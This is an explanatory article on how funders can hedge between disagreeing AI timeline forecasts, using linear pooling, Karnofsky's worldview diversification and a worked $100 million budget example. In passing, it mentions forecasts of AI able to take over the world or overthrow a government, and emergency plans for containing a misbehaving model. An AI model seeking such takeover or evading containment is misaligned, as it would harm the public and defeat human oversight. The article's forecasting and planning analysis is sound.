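# Hedging and worldview diversification when AI forecasts disagree

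## What does it mean to hedge between AI forecasts?

Hedging between AI forecasts means spending some money, time or political effort on preparing for a future one thinks less likely. The idea comes from finance, where an investor who holds a share may also buy something that gains value if the share falls. Here the uncertainty is about when artificial intelligence will transform the world. Preparing for an early date differs from preparing for a late one, and foundations, governments and students have to commit to some preparations before forecasters agree.

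In this field, a *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. A short timeline is a few years or less, and a long one is a decade or more. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, though many forecasters use a different threshold.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They place that threshold roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks,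 and so to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

The group held a different view in August, three months earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported that their timelines "haven't changed much". Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Then METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

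Others expect something similar slightly later. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the head of the Alignment Research Center gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Even colleagues can disagree widely. In spring 2026, forecasters at the forecasting group Sentinel gave median dates for superintelligence of 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050.

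Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and Kokotajlo together in late November how likely it is that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil said around 20% and Kokotajlo said above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

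In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in spring 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 and an 80% interval running from 3 years to 100 years. Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals were at odds with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later date from a survey of experts in April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come, expected it in 2050. The institute also polled "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, whose median year was 2047. Both groups answered before METR's estimate appeared, and forecasters have lately tended to underestimate AI, as Todd (2026) found in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

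Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have the forecast that differs most from the AI Futures Project's. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the economic and social effects of AI will unfold over decades, because organisations are slow to turn new methods into products and then to reorganise their work around those products.

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from the autumn of 2023 and is now out of date. Even so, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated it as the most recent large expert survey early this year, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, and labour to be fully automated by 2116.

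### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Those two dates came from the same survey but are 69 years apart. Full automation requires laboratories to build the machines and employers to deploy them, which explains some of the gap but hardly all of it. Sarma and colleagues add that framing the survey question differently can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. A planner therefore learns little from a single forecast year from such a survey without knowing how the question was worded.

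Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the events people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the arrival of a system with some particular set of abilities, a visible effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could happen years apart, so a reader could consistently accept both the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman researcher and Narayanan and Kapoor's decades for the effects on ordinary life. The two views fit together a little awkwardly, though, because Lifland and colleagues think automated research would speed everything up, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow part lies outside the laboratory.

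Differences in definition cannot explain the whole gap. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system exists. On skill alone, this is a lower bar than beating top experts at virtually everything, which Lifland and colleagues think may well happen before 2028. Yet the median expert on the panel expected the lower bar to be met in 2050. The cost limit and the need for a majority could explain a few years of the difference, and the METR evidence might explain a few more. The rest seems to be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

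Erdil and Kokotajlo are a more direct example, since they answered the same question about the same event. They disagree about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems find ways to get more research out of a fixed stock of computer chips, which yields better systems that repeat the process. Kokotajlo expects this loop to run a long way once AI research is automated. In the conversation with Patel, Erdil said the evidence was insufficient for high confidence and gave the loop a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Sarma and colleagues observe more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

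Another part of the gap comes from how the forecasts treat what people will choose to do. Christiano and the AI Futures Project both make their forecasts conditional on no slowdown, but the expert panel's question did not include that condition. Some slowing has begun. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reported that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January, and had asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve their successors. Delays of that size are very small compared with a gap of decades, but a long pause could make transformative AI arrive late even if the short forecasts were right about the pace of unhindered research.

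### Why the date changes what to do

A doctorate takes around five years, so a student who begins one in autumn 2027 will finish in about 2032. That is several years after Lifland and colleagues expect machines to replace the best human researchers. If the expert panel's median forecast is right, the same student would have about eighteen years of work ahead before AGI.

A new research field takes years to have much effect. In an essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and had to explain what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments seek them out. Someone who founds a comparable field today may do as much good by 2036, but if the decisive events come in 2028, they will have little more to show than a few papers and a first class of students.

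By contrast, an emergency plan for current techniques could be very valuable in 2028, but much of it might be obsolete by 2035. Such a plan might cover how a laboratory should contain a misbehaving model of the kind it runs today, whom it should call and what it should switch off. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years ago, and that another nine years could bring different core techniques, different leading companies and a different government in Washington.

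All three projects may be excellent, and a funder with enough money might want all of them. But each dollar or year of work can go to only one, and the right choice depends heavily on the date.

### The basic terms

A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. Ord has a credence of about one in five that transformative AI will come within the next five years. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Ord uses both concepts to consider whether to write another book. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, so it has a one-in-five chance of coming too late. Its expected value is therefore 80% of what it would be if time were no concern, which is a smaller loss than the phrase "there may not be time" suggests. The loss would be far larger for someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November numbers.

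A *worldview* is a set of contestable beliefs about facts, values and method that favours one kind of spending. A funder might believe that AI will soon automate its own improvement, that preventing a catastrophe matters more than any other good the funder could do, and that models of research speed are a better guide than surveys. Together these beliefs favour emergency work on current systems. Another funder could share the first belief but reject the second, and would spend its money elsewhere. Disagreements between funders are therefore often only partly about timelines.

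A *hedge* is an action taken because it would help if one's main forecast is wrong, so whether an action is a hedge depends on the forecast. Training a student who will graduate in 2032 would be a hedge for Kokotajlo, and making an emergency plan for 2028 would be one for Narayanan and Kapoor. Ord uses the word more narrowly, to mean shifting more effort towards the early arrival of advanced AI than its probability alone would warrant, because the world would be least prepared for it. Ord recommends this to governments, academics and civil society, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and may be betting on an early date.

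Choosing the right forecaster doesn't remove the need to hedge either, because forecasters are unsure of their own dates. In the spring, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. The forecast had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who trusted Kokotajlo completely and planned only for 2028 would have misread the forecast.

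*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model used to estimate them. The argument over the software-only singularity is a fair example. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how research turns into progress, and a better estimate of one number would probably not reconcile them. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where planners disagree about how likely an attack is but still prepare for it if it is plausible and would do serious harm.

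### Four responses and one example

Someone who has to act under this disagreement can respond in four broad ways.

- Bet on the best guess: choose the forecast that seems most probable and spend everything as if it were true.
- Split the budget: give each plausible forecast its own share of the money, or, in *worldview diversification*, put substantial resources behind each of several worldviews one finds plausible.
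- Pick actions that are good under every forecast: look for work that is worth its cost whether AI transforms the world in 2028 or in 2050.
- Keep options open: pay something now, in money or delay, for the ability to choose later, when more is known.

People can mix these, and usually do. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it presumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A pure bet on either short or long timelines fails this test. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about dates but agree that society needs a plan that makes sense.

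We can compare the four responses on one case using an invented foundation, the *example funder*, which has $100 million to spend. It has 40% credence in transformative AI arriving in three years and 60% in fifteen. It can fund two kinds of work. Short-timeline work, such as the emergency plan, achieves something only if the three-year forecast is right. Long-timeline work, such as doctorates and a new field, achieves something only if the fifteen-year forecast is right. For both, results grow with the square root of the money spent, so four times the money achieves twice as much. Both therefore have *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further dollar spent on the same kind of work achieves less than the one before. This happens because the first grants go to the best teams and the most obvious projects, after which good options are harder to find.

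All these numbers are illustrative. The 40% lies between Erdil's figure and Kokotajlo's for roughly the same period, but no forecaster supplied it, and the square root is a convenient curve that nobody has measured for AI safety grants. Real timelines spread over decades, and some projects would help on either date. If the funder backs only its best guess of fifteen years, it spends the whole $100 million on doctorates and the new field, and nothing on preparing for the other date, to which it gives a 40% chance.

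## Why not average the forecasts and act on the result?

Averaging the forecasts would give the example funder a date that has no probability under either forecast. With 40% credence in three years and 60% in fifteen, the mean is 10.2 years away, early in 2037. An emergency plan timed for that year would come seven years too late if the short forecast is right and almost five years too early if the long one is.

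"Averaging" can mean combining several forecasts into one probability distribution, which gives a probability for each possible date. It can also mean picking a single year from that distribution and planning for it. Combining the forecasts is often sensible, and most of the harm comes from planning for a single year.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts should leave everyone with a broad distribution. The people who disagree are well informed and come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge their evidence. Anyone who holds a narrow range has to assume that the others are almost certainly wrong.

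Many of these experts also have broad distributions. Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks a simple mixture of the three would be a decent forecast.

Kokotajlo's spring forecast peaks in 2028 and has its median in 2030, so giving a single year leaves out how spread out it is. Ord divides the forecast by US presidential term and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. On these numbers, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have an almost two in three chance of being wrong.

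Planning for the median year, 2030, does little better. Work that matures then comes too late in about half of cases. In about another quarter, the transformation comes after January 2037, by which time much of the work may be obsolete.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if doing so meant laying off all its software engineers. Lifland and colleagues reported that by August the median was November 2027, and in November they shortened their forecasts again. A funder that had fixed on 2030 in the spring would have had to redo its plan, while one that had used the whole distribution would already have had some money allocated to 2027 and could have moved more there.

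### How a linear pool works

The simplest way to combine distributions is the *linear pool*, which the statistician Mervyn Stone proposed in 1961. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the formula, which for *k* forecasters is:

f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + … + wₖfₖ(θ)

Here θ is the date, each f is one forecaster's distribution, and the weights w add up to one. Suppose forecaster A assigns a 70% probability to three years and 30% to fifteen, while B assigns 10% and 90%. Pooling these with equal weights gives the example funder's credences, which are (70% + 10%) / 2 = 40% for three years and 60% for fifteen.

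The linear pool keeps both dates, which some other methods do not. If A were certain of three years and B certain of fifteen, the pool would give each date a 50% chance. Quantile combination averages the dates at which the forecasters reach each level of probability, so it would return certainty of nine years, which both forecasters rule out.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that the pool's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of the individual forecasts plus the disagreement between them. If we measure uncertainty by variance (the average squared distance from the mean), the pool of A and B has a variance of 34.6. The average variance of the two forecasts accounts for 21.6 of this, and their disagreement accounts for the other 13.0, a bit over a third.

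This extra width can be a fault. Forecasters are *calibrated* if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Krüger proves that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident, meaning that it spreads its probability too widely. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) reaches the same conclusion about pooled expert opinion on the climate, but finds that the ordinary linear pool can be useful when the experts are overconfident.

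No one can yet be sure which case applies to AI timelines because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, no forecast of AGI has resolved. There is some sign of overconfidence, though. Under the AI Futures Project's August model, for instance, the acceleration that the project inferred in November was very unlikely. If other forecasters are also overconfident, the extra width is probably welcome.

### A single pooled forecast can still split the budget

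Pooling does not commit the funder to a single plan. If it spends *x* million dollars on short-timeline work and the rest on long-timeline work, its expected value is:

0.4√x + 0.6√(100 − x)

The expected value is largest when *x* is about 31. It is then 7.2, compared with 6.0 if the funder spends the whole $100 million on its best guess of fifteen years. Splitting the money does better because the first few million dollars spent on the emergency plan achieve so much more than the last few million spent on doctorates that they outweigh the lower probability of the short forecast.

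So a funder can arrive at a hedge from one set of probabilities and one calculation, without giving each worldview its own budget. But the hedge depends on diminishing returns. If the hundredth million achieved as much as the first, the same calculation would put all the money into the fifteen-year scenario.

### What goes wrong with pooling

Forecasters often share evidence and models, so weighting them equally can count the same reasoning several times. Suppose two colleagues of A adopt A's model and reach A's numbers. If the funder now weights all four forecasters equally, its credence in a three-year timeline rises from 40% to 55%, and its best spending on short-timeline work rises from $31 million to $60 million, even though it has learned nothing new about AI.

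Forecasters do something like this in practice. In August, Kokotajlo needed an estimate of how fast AI's boost to programmers' speed was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland and colleagues also estimated one key input to their model in three ways, using the length of coding tasks AI can do, programmers' speed and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But the rest of the model was the same each time, and within three months the pace of progress had surprised the group. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

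The weights are also open to dispute. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* describes two classic ways to set them. Robert Winkler let the decision-maker choose them by judgement, and Roger Cooke based them on tests of the experts' calibration and informativeness. For AGI, there is little evidence on which to base Cooke's weights. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' knowledge of the subject matters more than superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Yet the choice of weights can determine the budget. The funder should spend $10 million on short-timeline work if it gives A a quarter of the weight, and $60 million if it gives A three quarters.

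Fixed weights also give inconsistent results when new evidence arrives. A finding might be twice as likely if transformative AI is three years away as if it is fifteen. A would then move from 70% to 82% and B from 10% to 18%, so the equally weighted average of their new forecasts would be 50%. If the funder instead updated its pooled 40% directly, it would get 57%. The results differ because A had thought the finding more likely than B had, and the fixed weights don't reflect that. The two results would match if the funder also raised A's weight from 50% to 61%.

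Finally, the funder can't see from a pooled number which assumptions produced it. Two forecasters who both say 40% produce the same pool as A and B. But if A and B differ only over the software-only singularity, good evidence on that question could move the funder close to 70% or to 10%. If the forecasters agreed, the funder would have no such clue about what to watch. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to study the models behind the forecasts instead of averaging them like independent data points. They trace the disagreement to whether scaling up current methods is enough, how fast capabilities grow after AI reaches human level, and how quickly the economy absorbs the results. A funder can use the pool to set its budget and still keep the separate forecasts on file.

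### Are the forecasters peers?

Ord's case for a broad distribution relies partly on a philosophical argument about *epistemic peers*, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging a question. If two peers disagree, each can see that one of them has made a mistake, but neither has a reason, apart from the disputed reasoning itself, to think it was the other. Ord says that one's peers see things more clearly about half the time, so each should take the other's view about as seriously as their own.

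That "half" holds only if the two are equally reliable. A forecaster with a much better record has an independent reason to give the other less weight, and so does a funder choosing between them. Wilson (2026) compared AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional human forecasters in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the humans, nearly a tie. A team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below the humans. Adding weak forecasters made the combined forecast much worse, although the programs may well vary more in quality than the people who publish AI timelines.

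Differences in accuracy are harder to find among people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a similar weakness in large crowds. In an analysis of about a million resolved questions, crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Someone who forecasts elections as well as others do may therefore still forecast AI poorly.

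### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted in six months tended to take six to eighteen months. The table shows some of these forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
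|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
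| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher, surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

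Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most but still far too low. Todd also gave only a 7% chance of the mathematical result by December 2027.

These misses all point the same way, which favours the forecasters who expected faster progress. But Todd attributes many of them to the same uncertainty, so they are not seven separate tests. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who expected the new trend to continue would have done well on several rows.

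Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. These forecasts were again too low, but by much less than Todd's longer-range forecasts would suggest.

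The fastest forecasts weren't right about everything either. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, but events overall have moved only 70–90% as fast as in that scenario. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. That matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which depends on slow adoption outside the laboratories. A good record on benchmarks is a reason to trust a forecaster more about what laboratories will build next, but a much weaker reason to trust them about how soon those systems will transform the world.

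Giving the faster camp some extra weight seems justified, though it's hard to say how much. If the funder gave A twice B's weight, its credence in the three-year timeline would rise to 50%, and it would divide the $100 million equally. At four times B's weight, the credence would be 58%, and about $34 million would still go to doctorates and the new field.

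## When does splitting a budget beat backing the best guess?

Splitting a budget beats backing the best guess when each extra dollar spent on the favoured option achieves less than the one before, and the rival option is not far worse. Without diminishing returns, a funder who only wants to do the most good should put everything into one option.

### The case for concentration

Suppose that every million dollars achieves as much as the one before, and that a million spent on the right forecast does one unit of good. The example funder then expects 60 units from spending its $100 million on long-timeline work, 40 from spending it on short-timeline work, and 50 from an even split. Each million it moves from long-timeline to short-timeline work lowers the expected total by 0.2 units, no matter how many it has already moved.

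The even split's one advantage is that it produces 50 units whichever forecast is right, whereas long-timeline work alone has a 40% chance of producing nothing. People investing their own savings have good reason to prefer the safer option. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), argued that a foundation does not. He pointed out that an investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, while a foundation that fails to do any good suffers no comparable extra harm. Snowden (2019) reaches the same position in *Should we give to more than one charity?* by separating choices about one's own life from choices about other people's welfare. Snowden argues that someone choosing for others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

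The gaps between options can also be very large. Karnofsky compared campaigns to free hens from cages with a charity that prevents malaria. The campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and none if hens have no moral significance. A funder that gave the hens even a 1% chance of mattering that much would expect the campaigns to do about 100 times as much good per dollar as the malaria charity, and would expect to do much less good if it divided its money.

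The funder has to choose between AI forecasts before it knows when transformative AI will arrive, so the choice depends on the expected value of each option. For the example funder, those values are in a ratio of only 60 to 40, even though an emergency plan written for 2029 may be nearly worthless if transformative AI arrives in 2041.

### Karnofsky's ten worldviews

Karnofsky nevertheless recommended splitting, because returns diminish in most causes. Cash transfers to very poor people are an exception, since there are so many people to give to. For farm animal welfare or risks from advanced AI, he guessed roughly that ten times the money would accomplish about twice as much. He then imagined a funder choosing between ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the other nine.

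Suppose a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview and 5 in the best one. Spending the whole budget on the best worldview yields 10 units, twice as much as the first tenth alone. Splitting it evenly yields 5 from the best worldview and 1 from each of the other nine, for a total of 14. After the first tenth goes to the best worldview, the rest of the budget adds 5 units if spent there too and 9 if spread across the others.

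The funder can do better than an even split. If spending ten times as much does twice as much good at every scale, the best plan gives about 53% of the budget to the best worldview and a little over 5% to each of the others. That yields about 15.7.

The even split wins only if the best worldview is not too far ahead. If it were nine times as good as the others, backing it alone would tie with the even split, at 18 units each. At a hundred times as good, backing it alone would yield 200 units and the even split only 109. Karnofsky wrote that if one worldview's opportunities are better by orders of magnitude, this probably outweighs diminishing returns. Even then, the ideal split beats total concentration on paper, but by less than 1%, and it puts about 99% of the money behind one worldview. The cost of running nine other programmes would easily exceed that gain.

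Karnofsky also thought that mistakes strengthen the case for splitting. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is actually worth 1,000 and another is worth nothing, and the funder has no idea which. The even split then yields at least 1,008 units, while backing the apparent favourite yields 208 in expectation. The size of the gap depends on the invented figure of 1,000, but the mechanism is general. If each worldview has a one-in-ten chance of being the one worth 1,000, the apparent favourite has an expected value of 104 and each of the others about 101, so the funder has little reason to prefer it. Similarly, if a funder suspects it has badly misjudged how useful either kind of AI work is, it should treat the two as closer in value than it first estimated.

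### The general rule

A simple formula covers any number of options. Let *p* be the funder's credence that an option's forecast is right, *s* the stakes if it is, and *m* the money spent on it. Suppose the good done grows as mᵃ, where the exponent *a* measures how slowly returns diminish. At a = 1 returns are linear, and at a = 0.5 they follow the square root. The expected value of the whole budget is:

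p₁s₁m₁ᵃ + p₂s₂m₂ᵃ + … + pₖsₖmₖᵃ

If one more dollar would achieve more on the first option than on the second, the funder gains by moving a dollar across. It can stop when the last dollar achieves the same everywhere. The last dollar on an option achieves a × p × s × m^(a − 1), and making that equal across the options gives:

share of the budget ∝ (p × s)^(1/(1 − a))

For the square root the power is 2, so with equal stakes the example funder squares its credences. That gives 0.16 for the three-year forecast and 0.36 for the fifteen-year one, so they get 31% and 69% of the budget. Doubling a forecast's stakes has the same effect as doubling its credence, which matters if effort counts for more in one future than in the other.

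As *a* falls towards 0, the power falls towards 1, and each option's share approaches the funder's credence in it. As *a* rises towards 1, the power grows without limit, and the option with the highest credence gets almost the whole budget. The formula fails when returns are increasing, for example because a project needs a minimum sum to achieve anything. Splitting can then be a bad mistake.

The table shows how much the exponent matters, assuming equal stakes. The last column compares the best split with spending everything on the fifteen-year forecast.

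| Exponent *a* | Good done by ten times the money | Short-timeline share at 40% credence | Short-timeline share at 80% credence | Gain from splitting at 40% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 39% | 82% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 36% | 88% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 31% | 94% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 27% | 97% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times | 2% | Almost 100% | 0.2% |

### What the split is worth to the example funder

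With square-root returns, an even split is worth 7.1 units to the example funder. That is almost as much as the 7.2 from the best split and well above the 6.0 from backing only the likelier forecast.

The funder doesn't need to find the exact best split. Giving short-timeline work anywhere from about $7 million to $62 million comes within about 5% of the maximum, and the first $7 million provides about 70% of the gain from splitting. A funder that can't decide whether its credence is 35% or 45% can therefore pick a round number.

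Running a second programme also adds overheads. Karnofsky reported that Open Philanthropy saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on each cause, with one to three colleagues who followed it closely enough to give informed feedback. At 40% credence, the example funder could lose up to $30 million to such overheads and still do better by splitting.

The case for splitting weakens if one forecast becomes much more likely. A funder persuaded by the AI Futures Project's November update might put 80% on the three-year forecast. It should then give 94% of its money to short-timeline work, for an expected 8.2 units. Putting everything there yields 8.0, so spending the other $6 million elsewhere adds only about 0.2 units, and overheads of that size would cancel the gain. An even split yields just 7.1. With square-root returns and two forecasts, backing only the likelier one beats an even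 split once the funder's credence in it passes about 71%.

### How fast do returns diminish in AI safety?

Nobody has measured the exponent for AI safety funding. Karnofsky guessed that ten times the money does twice the good, which implies an exponent of 0.3, but he presented this guess as a rough way to express an intuition.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, needed similar numbers for a model of how quickly funders should spend. They used an exponent of 0.3 for safety research (90% range 0.1 to 0.6) and 0.2 for gaining influence over AI developers (90% range 0.1 to 0.5). Cook supplied these figures and reported spending at least five minutes on each of the model's inputs, "sometimes no more". The exponents also describe how a year's spending adds to a stock of research or influence, which is not quite the same as the good done by a whole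 budget.

When Cook and Corlouer multiplied the $4 billion they assumed was available by ten, utility in their model, which is roughly the chance that AGI goes well, rose by a factor of 2.1. This result is consistent with Karnofsky's view but adds little support for it, because it follows from guessed inputs. The model also has no single exponent relating money to utility. Going from a tenth of the $4 billion to the full sum raised utility by a factor of 3.4, because the model assumes that the chance of success climbs slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as preparation improves.

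Actual spending provides some indirect evidence about how quickly returns diminish. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could fund the best opportunities in a field such as AI risk, and that returns would diminish strongly beyond that. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The organisation says it is still finding many exciting opportunities, though it expects to keep turning down good proposals.

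If the opportunities had stayed the same over those two years, an exponent of 0.3 would mean that the last dollar spent in 2026 achieves less than a third of what the last dollar spent in 2024 did. Coefficient Giving may have accepted that drop, since shorter timelines are a reason to fund weaker projects now instead of waiting for better ones. But the opportunities have probably improved too. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that AI progress has given safety researchers better tools, drawn more qualified people into the field and increased politicians' interest. The spending figures can't separate these explanations, so they don't determine the exponent, but they do suggest that Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of where returns drop off is now far too low.

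The value of extra money also depends on staff time. In May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, estimated that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. If a funder hires one fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. With a fixed staff, extra money may achieve very little within twelve months, but over five years a funder can hire and train people to spend it well. The example funder's two kinds of work have the same exponent, which probably overstates the value of large budgets for short-timeline work, since a new organisation has little time to grow before 2029.

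An exponent between 0.3 and 0.5 seems a reasonable working assumption, though it rests mostly on judgement. Across that range, the example funder's best share for short-timeline work moves only from 36% to 31%.

### What other funders already spend

The example so far has assumed only one funder. In practice there are others, and the returns to a kind of work diminish as total spending on it from all funders grows.

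Suppose other funders already spend $20 million on short-timeline work and $80 million on long-timeline work. A newcomer with the example funder's credences still thinks the fifteen-year forecast more likely. But because so much less has gone into short-timeline work, its first dollar there achieves a third more in expectation than a dollar of long-timeline work. The newcomer should give its first $15.6 million entirely to short-timeline work, which brings the totals to $35.6 million and $80 million, the 4-to-9 ratio that the formula gives. It should then put 31 cents of each further dollar into short-timeline work and 69 cents into long-timeline work. With $100 million to spend, it would give about $42 million to short-timeline work and $58 million to long-timeline work.

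If the others had instead spent $50 million on each, the newcomer should give its first $62.5 million to long-timeline work. So two funders with the same beliefs can have quite different portfolios because they started giving at different times.

In reality, one funder is much larger than the others. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders that it expects to give around $1.85 billion in total this year, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that. The example funder's $100 million would be about 5% of one year's giving, enough to change a neglected area but not the whole field.

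A new funder can often find better opportunities than the largest funder's next-best grant. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2025 that the grants it could recommend to outside funders were typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Open Philanthropy was trying to attract donors at the time, but there are plausible reasons for such a gap. Good Ventures declines some promising grants, such as those to certain conservative policy groups, and many organisations want a wider range of funders.

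A group can do good work and still have an unfilled funding gap. In a reply to comments on the May 2026 recruitment post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker gave several possible reasons: the group may be looking for other funders, its extra projects may be useful but fall below the funder's bar, or the funder's staff may not have had time to look at it again. A newcomer needs to know which reason applies, because if the group is only waiting for another review, the large funder may soon pay for it anyway.

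### Why small donors should usually pick one cause

A donor with $10,000 can't move a field's total enough for diminishing returns to matter. The economist Steven Landsburg made this argument in a column for *Slate*, *Giving your all* (1997). In his example, you plan to give $100 to the aid charity CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, then learn that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE. You wouldn't decide that CARE no longer needs your money and switch today's gift to the Cancer Society. If the stranger's $100 doesn't change which charity is the better choice, your own $100 doesn't either, so tomorrow's gift should go to CARE too.

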